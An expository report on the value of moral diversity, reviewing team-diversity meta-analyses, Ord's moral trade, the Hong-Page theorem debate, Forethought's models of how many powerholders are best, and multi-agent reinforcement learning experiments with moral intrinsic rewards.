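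In 2012, Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn combined 116 studies of conflict within groups. Personal conflict consistently went with worse results, whereas disagreement about the task had no clear overall link with performance and did less harm when it didn't turn personal. This matters for moral diversity because people readily take moral disagreement personally. In 2024, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined 615 reports on diversity and team performance. Demographic, job-related and cognitive differences all correlated positively with performance on average, but each correlation was below 0.1, equivalent to less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Correlations this small make sweeping claims that diversity helps or ruins teams hard to believe. However, none of these categories isolates moral values, so moral diversity could still have a larger effect in either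 direction.

Field studies are also harder to interpret because people choose whom they work with. Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom found that people were less willing to mix across moral differences than across demographic ones. If people act on this preference, those who clash with their colleagues over morals will avoid joining them or will leave early. Researchers will then be studying teams whose members can tolerate their differences, and moral diversity will look less harmful than it would in teams formed at random. It can also look more harmful than it is, if managers give the most contentious projects to the most varied teams or if a team's failure affects how its members answer survey questions.

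Correlations also make it hard to separate the effect of variation from the effect of the average. Suppose researchers rate how much each employee cares about doing a fair share of the work, from 1 to 5. One team scores 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. The second team is more diverse, but it also has a lower average and a shirker. If it does worse, researchers who measure only diversity will attribute to the mixture harm that the shirker would have done in any team. Adjusting for the average helps only if the data include teams with similar averages and different amounts of variation. Such teams are scarce when most people score near the top, because a team can't average close to 5 and still vary much.

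An employer could avoid several of these problems by measuring new employees' values before assigning them to teams at random. Employees couldn't choose like-minded teammates at the start, and the ratings would predate any success or failure. The employer would still need enough teams of moderate people to compare with teams that mix saints and shirkers but have the same average.

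## What can agents gain from holding different values?

In a public goods game everyone wants money, and the players differ mainly in how much of it they will give up for the group. Outside the laboratory, people also want different things for the world. These differences can make it harder to work together, as the studies of teams suggest, but they also let people do each other favors with little effort. If Victoria cares a lot about something Paul could easily do, the two can make a deal they would have no reason to make if they valued the same things. People with different values may also notice moral truths, or better ways to live, that a like-minded group would miss.

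### Trading across a moral disagreement

A moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that makes the world better according to each of them. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. He thinks animals don't matter morally, so he eats meat, mostly for convenience. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something that matters much more to them.

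Suppose that each change costs the person who makes it 2, by that person's own lights, and that the other values it at 5.

| | Value by Victoria's lights | Value by Paul's lights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 0 | 0 |
| Only Victoria changes | −2 | 5 |
| Only Paul changes | 5 | −2 |
| Both change | 3 | 3 |

If two agents make no deal, neither changes. Either can refuse a deal that seems worse than no deal, so the only possible deal is for both to change.

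Even people with opposite views can trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The trade can still make sense if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two original donations together as worth a net $500 to their own campaign. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

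Sometimes no single option is better for both people than what they would do by default. Suppose two friends have a free afternoon, and each values working separately on their own causes at 10. Working together on one cause is worth 16 to the friend whose cause it is and 8 to the other. Neither will agree to simply join the other's project, but both should agree to toss a coin to choose the cause, because an even chance of 16 or 8 is worth 12 on average. Ord also suggests side payments, such as redirecting part of one's charitable giving to the other person's cause.

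These gains are relative to what the same people would do without a deal, so they don't show that a mixed group does better than a uniform one. If Paul shared Victoria's concern for animals, he would give up meat without being asked, and she would get 5 instead of 3. Paul would also prefer a friend who already gave generously to the poor. Each would do better, by their own values, with a partner who shared those values. Moral trade recovers part of what they lose by disagreeing, which is especially useful when neither can change the other's mind.

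### Broken promises, disputed baselines and threats

Ord observes that moral trade is rarer than ordinary trade and thinks the main practical obstacle is lack of trust. The table above shows a prisoner's dilemma. Victoria scores 2 more by keeping her money whatever Paul does, and Paul has the same reason to keep eating meat. Unlike a shopper who can see the apples she is buying, Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats.

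Friends may trust each other to keep a deal. Others can ask for donation receipts and end the deal if the other side stops keeping it, or put down a deposit that they lose if they are caught cheating. If breaking the deal saves someone 2 and the chance of being caught is one in five, a deposit of more than 10 is enough to deter cheating. Moral views also affect who makes a good partner. Ord notes that someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong can make a credible promise. But someone who judges each act by its consequences may conclude that she should break hers if nobody will find out and the money would do more good elsewhere.

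Monitoring doesn't help when the parties dispute the baseline, which is what each would have done without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria loses 2 and gains nothing from the deal. Even Paul may not know whether he would have changed. If Victoria thinks there is a probability r that he would have, the deal is worth 5(1 − r) − 2 to her, so she should refuse once r exceeds 60%. Ord thinks such doubts are easiest to settle in short deals between people who trust each other to judge honestly.

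Voters have tried moral trade on a larger scale. Before the 2000 American presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Gore gained votes where they might decide the election, while Nader kept his share of the national vote. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair equal donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

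The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behavior. Ord mentions that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. An agent can go further and make a threat. Suppose that Paul could easily fund something that Victoria values at −5, and says he will do so unless she does something she values at −2. Giving in is better for her than letting him carry out the threat, but she would be better off if he couldn't make it. Someone who shared her concern for animals would be unwilling to make this threat, so the difference in values that makes trade easy also makes extortion easy. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, consider trade and compromise a plausible route to a very good future, but warn that threats could cancel or even reverse the gains.

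A trade can also harm outsiders. Two people might make a trade that both consider an improvement but a third considers a disaster. Ord thinks the good effects on third parties would usually outweigh the bad ones if people of all moral views took part. That seems less likely if only a few rich or powerful groups can trade.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society should allow different "experiments of living", as long as they do not injure others. People can be wrong about how to live, so they need to see the alternatives in practice. A way of life that others find absurd may suit some people better, or even everyone, but nobody can find this out if custom forces everyone to live alike.

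*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, reports a similar argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and C. Thi Nguyen about moral ideas. Most unusual moral visions are mistaken, but a few are advances, such as the first calls to abolish slavery. Suppose one unusual vision in fifty is an advance. If fifty people all hold the same unusual vision, there is a 2% chance that they are right. If they hold different ones, each with an independent 2% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is. Each person is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the difference comes from variation alone.

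The group benefits only if the other members recognise the advance and adopt it. Moral experiments are harder to learn from than scientific ones. If a commune abolishes private property, observers who value equality may call it a success while those who value privacy call it a failure, even if they agree about everything that happened. The argument works best when observers share some standard, such as whether the members are happy and choose to stay, or when seeing the result changes what they value. Failed experiments also harm people, including children who didn't choose to take part.

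The philosopher Ryan Muldoon has developed Mill's idea into an account of how a society should handle disagreement. He treats diversity as a resource, because people with different perspectives notice different things about a social arrangement and suggest different changes to it. A society can then keep revising its rules as it learns from them. Muldoon disagrees with John Rawls, who encouraged citizens to debate in terms of the political values they share rather than the religious or moral doctrines on which they differ. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Muldoon's book, he considers Rawls's approach an ineffective solution to social instability. The approach also leaves out of public debate the reasons that other people are least likely to have considered, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn from each other.

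Moral differences may be useful even if nobody learns from them. *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025), written for a paper in progress, contrasts a warrior for justice with an empathetic, kind person and suggests that a society may do better with both. Nguyen and Bailey think people achieve more together when they care intensely about different things, such as curing cancer, helping the homeless or protesting against an unjust government. People with identical values could also divide up this work, just as colleagues with one goal take on different jobs. But people with different concerns have the advantage that they take up different causes without anyone assigning them, and keep working on them when nobody is checking.

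### Can varied problem solvers beat better ones?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that many people cite as proof that diversity beats ability. They also ran a simulation, described in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, in which diverse teams of middling agents could outperform teams of the best individual agents. The possible solutions to a problem lie around a circle, and each has a random value. An agent's search rule determines which positions it checks, for instance 2, 5 and 9 steps ahead. Each agent starts from the best solution the team has found so far, and the team stops when nobody can improve on it.

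*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* argues that agents who search differently explore more of the possibilities and rarely get stuck in the same place. The best individual agents tend to search in similar ways, so a team of them often gets stuck together. Diversity has this advantage only when the problem has many misleading dead ends and there are many possible search rules.

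*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) uses a small example to show how a diverse team can outperform a less diverse one. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, and each solver either improves a solution or leaves it unchanged. The last row of the table, calculated from the other rows, gives the average value a solver reaches if all four starting points are equally likely.

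| Starting solution | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (worth 0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (worth 0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (worth 0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (worth 1) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but two copies of it are no better than one, because both get stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach at least c from every starting point and average 0.81, so the two weaker solvers beat two copies of the best one. Solvers 1 and 2 together do better still and always reach d, so ability still matters in choosing a team.

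The theorem applies this reasoning to very large groups. It assumes that one type of solver is the best on average, that the pool contains unlimited copies of each type, and that some type can improve any imperfect solution. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the best type, so they get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every type, so someone can always improve the solution until the team reaches the best one.

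In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was far less significant than its reputation suggested. She pointed out that it requires every solution to have a different value, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. Without this condition, solvers could keep switching between equally mediocre solutions. She argued that the corrected theorem is close to trivial, and she attributed the success of the diverse teams in the simulation to randomness rather than diversity.

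Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page in 2017. In 2019 Daniel Singer argued that choosing a team at random helps because it produces a mix of search rules, so diversity rather than randomness explains the simulation's result. But Romaniega considers the theorem uninformative even if its mathematics is repaired. He argues that its assumptions about copies largely determine the result, and that a team needs someone who can make progress where the others fail. When he replaced these assumptions with ones he considers more realistic, including a ban on copies, ability mattered much more than diversity.

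Evidence from other tasks also doesn't show that diversity or individual ability matters more in general. According to studies cited in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

### Why the theorem doesn't extend to conflicting goals

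All of Hong and Page's solvers rank the solutions the same way. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that the solvers differ in their perspectives, meaning how they picture the possible solutions, and in their heuristics, meaning how they search. One solver can build on another's work only because they agree on what counts as an improvement.

Suppose Solver 1 in the example gets a partner who ranks the four solutions in reverse. Solver 1 changes a to b, the partner changes b back to a, and they repeat this forever. If every change needs both solvers' consent, nothing changes, because each solver sees the other's improvements as losses. It isn't clear what it would mean for this team to do well, because its members have no common measure of success.

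Moral diversity can still help a group solve problems when its members share a goal. A libertarian and a socialist who both want fewer road deaths may think of different policies, and the theorem's logic could apply to them. But the benefit comes from their different ways of searching, and an engineer and a doctor with identical politics might provide it just as well. People whose goals differ only in part can also search together for deals that they all prefer to the default, as Rebecca and Christopher did. Different ways of searching may help them find such deals, but they still have to bargain over which one to accept.

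### How many people should hold power?

*The value of moral diversity*, an essay published by the research organization Forethought in April 2026, tries to quantify some of these benefits. It considers a future in which rapid progress in AI lets either a small number of people or a much larger one control most of the world's resources. It examines how many such powerholders would be best, assuming they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do.

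Having more powerholders can make it worthwhile to fund moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, argues that people who care somewhat about such goods, but more about their own selfish goals, could gain a lot by funding them jointly. Suppose that each of N people has one unit to spend. A unit spent on a private project is worth 1 to the person who spends it, while a unit spent on a shared good is worth m to each person. Everyone gets 1 if they all fund their private projects and m × N if they all fund the shared good, so they can all agree to fund it only if N is at least 1/m. If m is 0.001, a thousand people break even and two thousand people each get 2.

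This is the public goods game again, where m was 0.4 and N was 4. Everyone would still prefer the others to pay, so the deal needs a government or some other way of holding people to it. The deal also depends on people disagreeing about what they want most but agreeing about something they want less. If they all had the same favorite project, they would fund that instead.

Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, a thousand powerholders have a 50% chance of being numerous enough to fund a given shared good, and a million have a 100% chance. Larger groups can also make other deals. In one Forethought example, people value copies of themselves at 1, the glory of their own nation at 0.8 and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 0.11. Ten people, each from a different nation, would agree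 to fund hedonium, which gives each of them 1.1. With twenty people, two from each nation, Forethought's formula gives each person 2.2 if all twenty fund hedonium and 1.6 if they pair up to promote their nations. Forethought claims they would all rather pair up, but that is true only if large deals are much harder to make than small ones.

Powerholders might also think better about their values if there are more of them. A lone dictator can surround himself with flatterers, whereas powerholders of equal standing can safely contradict each other. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. A few people might go further and have AI systems build the strongest case for every moral view they can find. If only one in 10,000 people would do this, a group would need about 10,000 powerholders to include one such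 person on average.

### Rare champions and rare destroyers

Another of Forethought's models, which it credits to MacAskill, concerns people who are strongly committed to the right values. The essay calls them bodhisattvas, and this report calls them champions. Champions and their rivals both want vast resources, but for conflicting purposes. Everyone else cares little about what happens in distant galaxies, so champions and rivals can buy the resources there cheaply. If there are B champions and R rivals, the future achieves a share B/(R + B) of its possible value, or nothing if there are no champions.

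Forethought then adds destroyers, each of whom can reduce the value of everything to zero. It thinks one person is unlikely to have this power, but gives the example of triggering a physical process that destroys the universe. The table shows expected values calculated from the model, assuming that one person in 10,000 is a champion and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column also assumes that one in 10,000 is a destroyer.

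| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5,500 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Without destroyers, the expected value is ½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ), which is half the probability that the group includes at least one champion or rival. The value rises with group size and levels off at 0.5, because a large group almost certainly includes a champion or rival and the two are equally common. With destroyers, the expected value is ½ × (0.9999ᴺ − 0.9997ᴺ). It peaks at about 5,500 powerholders, beyond which the added risk of a destroyer outweighs the added chance of a champion. A group of 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no destroyers.

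Larger groups gain because one champion can do a great deal with resources that easygoing people don't want. Their members are no better on average, since the expected shares of each type are the same at every group size. One champion is almost enough for a good result, as in a best-shot task, unless the group also has a destroyer, who ruins the result, as in a weakest-link task. If everyone were either a champion or a rival, in equal numbers, the expected value would be 0.5 for any number of powerholders. A group of only champions would achieve the full value of 1, but choosing such a group would require knowing which values are right and who holds them.

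Forethought's best estimate from all its models is that the ideal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. It suspects the true figure is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The estimate depends heavily on guesses. Forethought puts the share of champions anywhere from one person in four to one in a million, and the share of destroyers anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

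The result depends heavily on these guesses. If destroyers are one in a million and the other rates stay at one in 10,000, the best number of powerholders rises from about 5,500 to about 26,500, and the expected value at that number rises from 0.19 to 0.48. If instead champions and rivals are one in a million and destroyers are one in 10,000, the expected value never exceeds 0.004. More rivals also lower the maximum expected value, which levels off at about 0.01 when there are a hundred rivals for every champion and no destroyers.

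Forethought acknowledges that the powerholders may also be much more alike than the model assumes. People who seize power together often come from the same company, government or social circle. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to ten factions, each with identical values, there would be only ten independent chances of including a champion. The expected value without destroyers would be about 0.001 instead of 0.43.

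## What happens when agents with different moral rewards learn together?

Forethought's models specify what each type of person will do. In reinforcement learning, researchers specify only what each agent values, and the agent learns by trial and error how to act on it. Researchers can retrain the same population with one disposition changed, which nobody can do with a firm or a country. Unlike language models, these agents start with no knowledge of human norms, so their moral behavior comes only from their rewards and the other agents they meet.

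### Writing a moral preference as a reward

In a game, a reinforcement learner's reward is normally its own payoff. To give an agent a moral disposition, researchers use an intrinsic reward, a number that the program calculates from what happened and either adds to the payoff or uses in its place. Tennant and colleagues replaced the payoff entirely. In a prisoner's dilemma where the agent gets a and its partner gets b, their four prosocial types learn from these rewards:

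- The utilitarian agent gets a + b.
- The deontological agent, named after the view that morality consists in following rules, gets −5 if it defects against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and 0 otherwise.
- The equality agent gets 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).
- The kindness agent gets 5 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects.

The table below shows the rewards under the payoffs used earlier, which the selfish row repeats. The rewards in the deontological row are for a partner that repeats its last move.

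| | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The deontological and kindness rewards don't depend on payoffs, so these agents learn nothing from being cheated. Tennant and colleagues also built an antisocial opposite of each type. For example, the aggression agent gets a reward of 5 for defecting, and the malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator.

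McKee and colleagues kept the payoff and subtracted a penalty from it. Their agents have a social value orientation, the target angle described in the first section. The program first turns the actual split of rewards into an angle:

actual angle = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward).

For example, an agent is at 75° if the others earn on average 3.7 times as much as it does. The agent then learns from

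own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|,

where w sets how much the split matters. Because the agent's own reward stays in the formula, even a pure altruist (90°) still gains something by eating an apple. And an agent with a target of 0° is slightly worse than selfish, since it incurs a penalty whenever the others earn anything.

In *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues used a different preference, a dislike of unequal rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose restate the formula in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026). Each agent keeps a running total of everyone's recent rewards. It loses reward equal to α times the amount by which others are ahead of it, plus β times the amount by which it is ahead of them, with both amounts averaged over all the other agents. Suppose four agents have 10 apples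 each and a fifth, who was cleaning, has none. The cleaner loses 10α. Each of the others is ahead of one of the four other agents, so it loses 2.5β. The β penalty gives an agent a reason to take its turn at cleaning, and the α penalty gives it a reason to punish whoever has more.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2018 paper with the observation that agents can cooperate more when their intrinsic rewards differ. McKee and colleagues set out to study such differences directly.

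### Altruists can't all come last

McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations and 80 mixed ones for each of their two games. They drew the thirty targets in each mixed population from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives total returns, with equality scores in parentheses.

| Average target | HarvestPatch, uniform | HarvestPatch, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
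|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 (0.90) | – | −9.9 (0.16) | – |
| 15° | – | 553 (0.90) | – | −0.1 (0.34) |
| 30° | – | 659 (0.94) | – | 2.0 (0.40) |
| 45° | 666 (0.97) | 764 (0.95) | 1.1 (0.54) | 6.3 (0.38) |
| 60° | – | 861 (0.91) | – | 319 (0.64) |
| 75° | – | 1,168 (0.76) | – | 1,939 (0.87) |
| 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | – | 564 (0.41) | – |

The averages of the mixed and uniform populations match only at 45°, where the mixed populations' lead in HarvestPatch is small compared with their spread. In Cleanup, their lead at 45° is about five points of reward, while the best populations earned nearly 2,000. The uniform populations also scored higher on equality at 45°, slightly in HarvestPatch and clearly in Cleanup.

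Equality is low among uniform altruists because each agent's target is for the others to have everything, and five agents can't all have less than the group's average. The next table shows the total distance between target and actual angles for a group of five, first if they share everything equally and then if one agent takes everything.

| Everyone's target | Equal shares | One agent takes everything |
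|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0° | 225° |
| 75° | 150° | 135° |
| 90° | 225° | 90° |

With equal shares, every agent is at 45°, so five altruists each miss their 90° target by 45°. If one agent takes everything, the other four are exactly at 90°, and only the taker misses, by 90°. Each agent learns for itself, so the group may not reach the smallest total miss. But most altruists meet their target when the division is unequal, which explains why a few of them specialised in taking nearly everything, against their own preferences.

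Specialists of this kind can also waste effort, because the experimenters randomly drew a new group of five from the thirty agents for every episode. For example, if six of the thirty agents always eat and the rest always clean, 30% of groups contain no eater. In those groups, the orchard fills with apples that nobody picks. This may be one reason uniform altruists did worse in Cleanup than in HarvestPatch, where each agent can harvest its own patch.

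Mixing can break the deadlock because agents with different targets have a basis for taking different roles. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game, with an average target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. In both games, differences in moral reward produced differences in behavior that helped the group. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and left for the river while apples were still in sight. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which prevented crowding.

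However, a target of 75° might have worked well without any mixing. The second table shows that equal and unequal shares satisfy such agents about equally, so a uniform population at 75° would have much less incentive to create inequality than pure altruists do. The average target also has a very large effect in Cleanup, where raising it from 60° to 75° multiplied the mixed populations' return by six. The successful mixed populations covered only a narrow range. With a standard deviation of 7.5°, nearly all their targets lay between 60° and 90°, so almost every agent was a strong or very strong altruist and practically none were selfish.

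McKee and colleagues' main evidence for diversity is median return, which was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. Both differences were statistically significant. But these figures pool populations with very different averages. In HarvestPatch, uniform populations at 0° and 45° divided their returns almost equally, so their typical agents must have earned about 20 and 22. The three kinds of uniform population averaged 15.8, so the typical pure altruist must have earned only about 6, although the mean among altruists was 52. Much of the gap in median return therefore comes from a failure specific to pure altruists, rather than from uniformity in general.

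### Uniform agents that share the work

If unequal division is specific to pure altruism, a uniform population with some other preference might avoid it. Mohamed and colleagues provide recent evidence that this is possible, though their most productive group did not avoid it. They trained groups of five agents in their own version of Cleanup, giving every agent in a group the same preference. In the most productive version, each agent could see the others' rewards and gained when their average rose. The group earned 1,530 per episode, but its poorest member earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. McKee and colleagues had found the same division of labor with a different formula and learning algorithm.

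Groups of inequity-averse agents shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, with about a fifth of each per agent, and earned only about 12% less in total. All the agents in a group had the same values. Their aversion to inequity itself made sharing attractive, because an agent that ate while others cleaned would be ahead of them and lose reward.

This worked only when the agents could accurately estimate how well off the others were. In Mohamed and colleagues' design, an agent doesn't see what others earn. It learns a model of its own rewards and uses it to estimate what it would have earned so far in another agent's place, and what it would earn there in the near future. The future estimate matters because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than it is, since apples are about to grow for it. When agents saw only each other's actual rewards and were strongly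 averse to being ahead, they stopped eating. When agents could see only a limited window around themselves, their estimates of the future misled them and cooperation collapsed. McKee's agents had a window of the same size, so inequity aversion might not have helped them.

Mohamed and colleagues also show why identical agents find it hard to take turns. In their Escape Room game, each agent can pull a lever, which lowers its reward by 1, or wait at a door. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull at once, and everyone waiting there gets a reward of 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull and two escape. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever every time. The researchers then gave the agents a record of who had earned most. This spread the losses around, but the groups earned only about a quarter of the best total,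 because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was to pull.

Moral differences could settle who contributes, just as differences in how much each agent would lose by punishing settled who would punish in the volunteer's dilemma. But the most altruistic agents would then contribute every time, which is efficient but unfair. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) instead gives every agent both an altruistic preference, which leads agents to contribute to the public good, and a fairness preference, which leads them to do so mutually. If this works in general, a designer may be able to get the benefit of two moral dispositions without having two kinds of agent.

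### Rule-followers who choose to be exploited

Tennant and colleagues let agents choose whom they deal with, which the games above don't allow. At the start of each episode, each of the sixteen agents sees everyone's last move and picks a partner, and each pair then plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learn both whom to pick and how to play. The researchers ran each of the nine populations 20 times, with 30,000 episodes per run.

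Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority. It was about 60% with a deontological majority, lower with an equality majority, and lowest with a majority of agents that tried to minimise the total payoff. Most of the 70% is explained by the number of agents that learn to cooperate almost always. In a population with a utilitarian majority, these are the eight utilitarians, one deontological agent and one kind agent. They alone would produce about 63% cooperation if all agents played equally often.

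The population with a deontological majority did worse, despite having the same number of reliable cooperators, because deontological agents preferred partners that nearly always defected. They most often chose the aggressive agent and the one that tried to minimise the total payoff, and these partners repeatedly defected against them.

The reward explains this self-defeating choice. A deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner who last cooperated, and nothing else affects its reward. The program makes each agent move at random 5% of the time to keep it exploring, and half of those random moves are defections. With a cooperative partner, the agent therefore loses an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.125 per game through accidental violations. With a partner who always defects, it can't break its rule and loses nothing. So it learns that defectors are safer partners, even though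 it gets a payoff of 0 from them.

A utilitarian agent has the opposite incentive. When it cooperates, it earns a reward of 6 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, so it does better by seeking out cooperators. Both types almost always cooperate once paired, so they would look equally good in a test that assigned them partners. Their values lead to different results only when they can choose among partners who differ.

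The deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of any type, but they often scored high on their own moral reward. They also supported the worst members of the population, since the aggressive agent and the total-payoff minimiser earned especially high payoffs among them. Tennant and colleagues conclude that narrowly defined norms can lead agents to sabotage themselves and harm the whole group.

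Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in nearly every population, but their cooperation stayed near 40% when most agents were equality agents, compared with about 10% when most were utilitarians. One likely reason is that utilitarians cooperate whatever their partner does, so a selfish agent can defect without retaliation. An equality agent does best by matching its partner's move, which makes defection less rewarding. The drawback is that the population with an equality majority reached equality through mutual defection as much as through mutual cooperation.

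None of the nine populations was uniform, but there are hints that mixing hurt in two cases. A population made up only of deontological agents would have no defectors to choose, and since these agents quickly learn almost complete cooperation, each would probably earn close to 3 per game. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi reported in 2020 that a population of purely selfish agents could learn to cooperate when agents chose their partners, because everyone preferred cooperators and wanted to be chosen. In the mixed populations, some agents preferred defectors, which weakened the incentive to cooperate. A direct test would require training uniform populations in exactly the same way.

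### Can an agent learn better manners from varied partners?

Training with a mixed population might also prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, since an agent that has met only one kind may respond poorly to another. Madhushani and colleagues tested this by training small groups of agents with targets ranging from −15° (mildly competitive) to 75°, plus a pure altruist in one game. The agents learned clearly different behavior, as intended, while groups of selfish agents behaved much alike. The researchers then froze these agents, trained a new selfish learner against them, and tested it with partners it had never met.

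The results depended on the game. Suppose a selfish agent's partner cooperates with probability p. In their version of Stag Hunt, cooperating brings the agent 4p on average and defecting brings 2, so it should cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time. In Chicken, cooperating brings 2 + p and defecting brings 5p, so the agent should do the opposite of what its partner usually does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating brings 3p and defecting brings 1 + 4p, so the agent should always defect.

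The table shows the learner's average score with unfamiliar partners, scaled so that the best agent tested in each situation gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In Stag Hunt, selfish agents had settled into defection, so a learner trained with them always defected. The learner trained with varied partners had also played with cooperators and learned to match its partner's move, which gave it a small advantage. It also learned to adapt in Chicken, but it cooperated too rarely with unfamiliar partners that mixed the two moves, and scored lower overall. These differences are small, come from three training runs, and measure the performance of one selfish newcomer rather than the group.

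The failure in the prisoner's dilemma is the most informative. Several of the unfamiliar partners played tit for tat or permanently stopped cooperating after a partner defected, so a learner would have gained by cooperating with them. But the varied agents it had trained with had learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what their partner did, so constant defection was the best reply to them. Diversity in moral targets had not produced any agents that rewarded cooperation, the kind of partner that made variation useful in McNamara's models of repeated games.

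In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms feed the eater and others feed everyone else, the learner benefited more from variety in its partners' competence than from variety in their values. Its score rose much more when training also included earlier, less skilled versions of its partners, reaching 0.76 with varied partners and 0.85 with selfish ones.

### Who learns to punish?

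The agents in HarvestPatch and Cleanup could also fire a beam that reduced another agent's reward by 50 and their own by 1. The punisher lost far less, relative to the target, than in the laboratory games with people, where each unit spent took three from the target. Even so, selfish populations did not learn to discipline free riders. At first they fired at each other constantly, which drove their returns below zero. Their returns then improved as they learned not to fire at all, but they kept exhausting the apple patches and neglecting the river.

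Agents with a motive to punish can do even worse. In another apple-harvesting game with the same beam, Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents that could see each other's rewards. Each agent lost reward when it was behind, so it had a reason to fire at whoever was ahead. Some groups almost stopped harvesting, and in others the agents fired at one another. The average total return was −1,935, equivalent to about 38 hits per episode with no apples harvested. Conflicting norms did not cause the damage, because every agent had the same aversion to inequity.

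Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied when learning agents would punish the right targets. Five identically built agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could then punish either their partner or a member of another pair. Each punishment took 10 from the punisher's reward and 3 from the target's. An agent that punished a defector then received 7 in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

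Every population learned to cooperate when justified punishment gave the punisher a net gain, and none did otherwise. Agents gained reputation by cooperating and by punishing defectors, and in some populations they could choose partners by reputation, but they still didn't learn to punish when doing so left them worse off. Reputation and partner choice therefore failed to solve the second-order free-rider problem for these learners.

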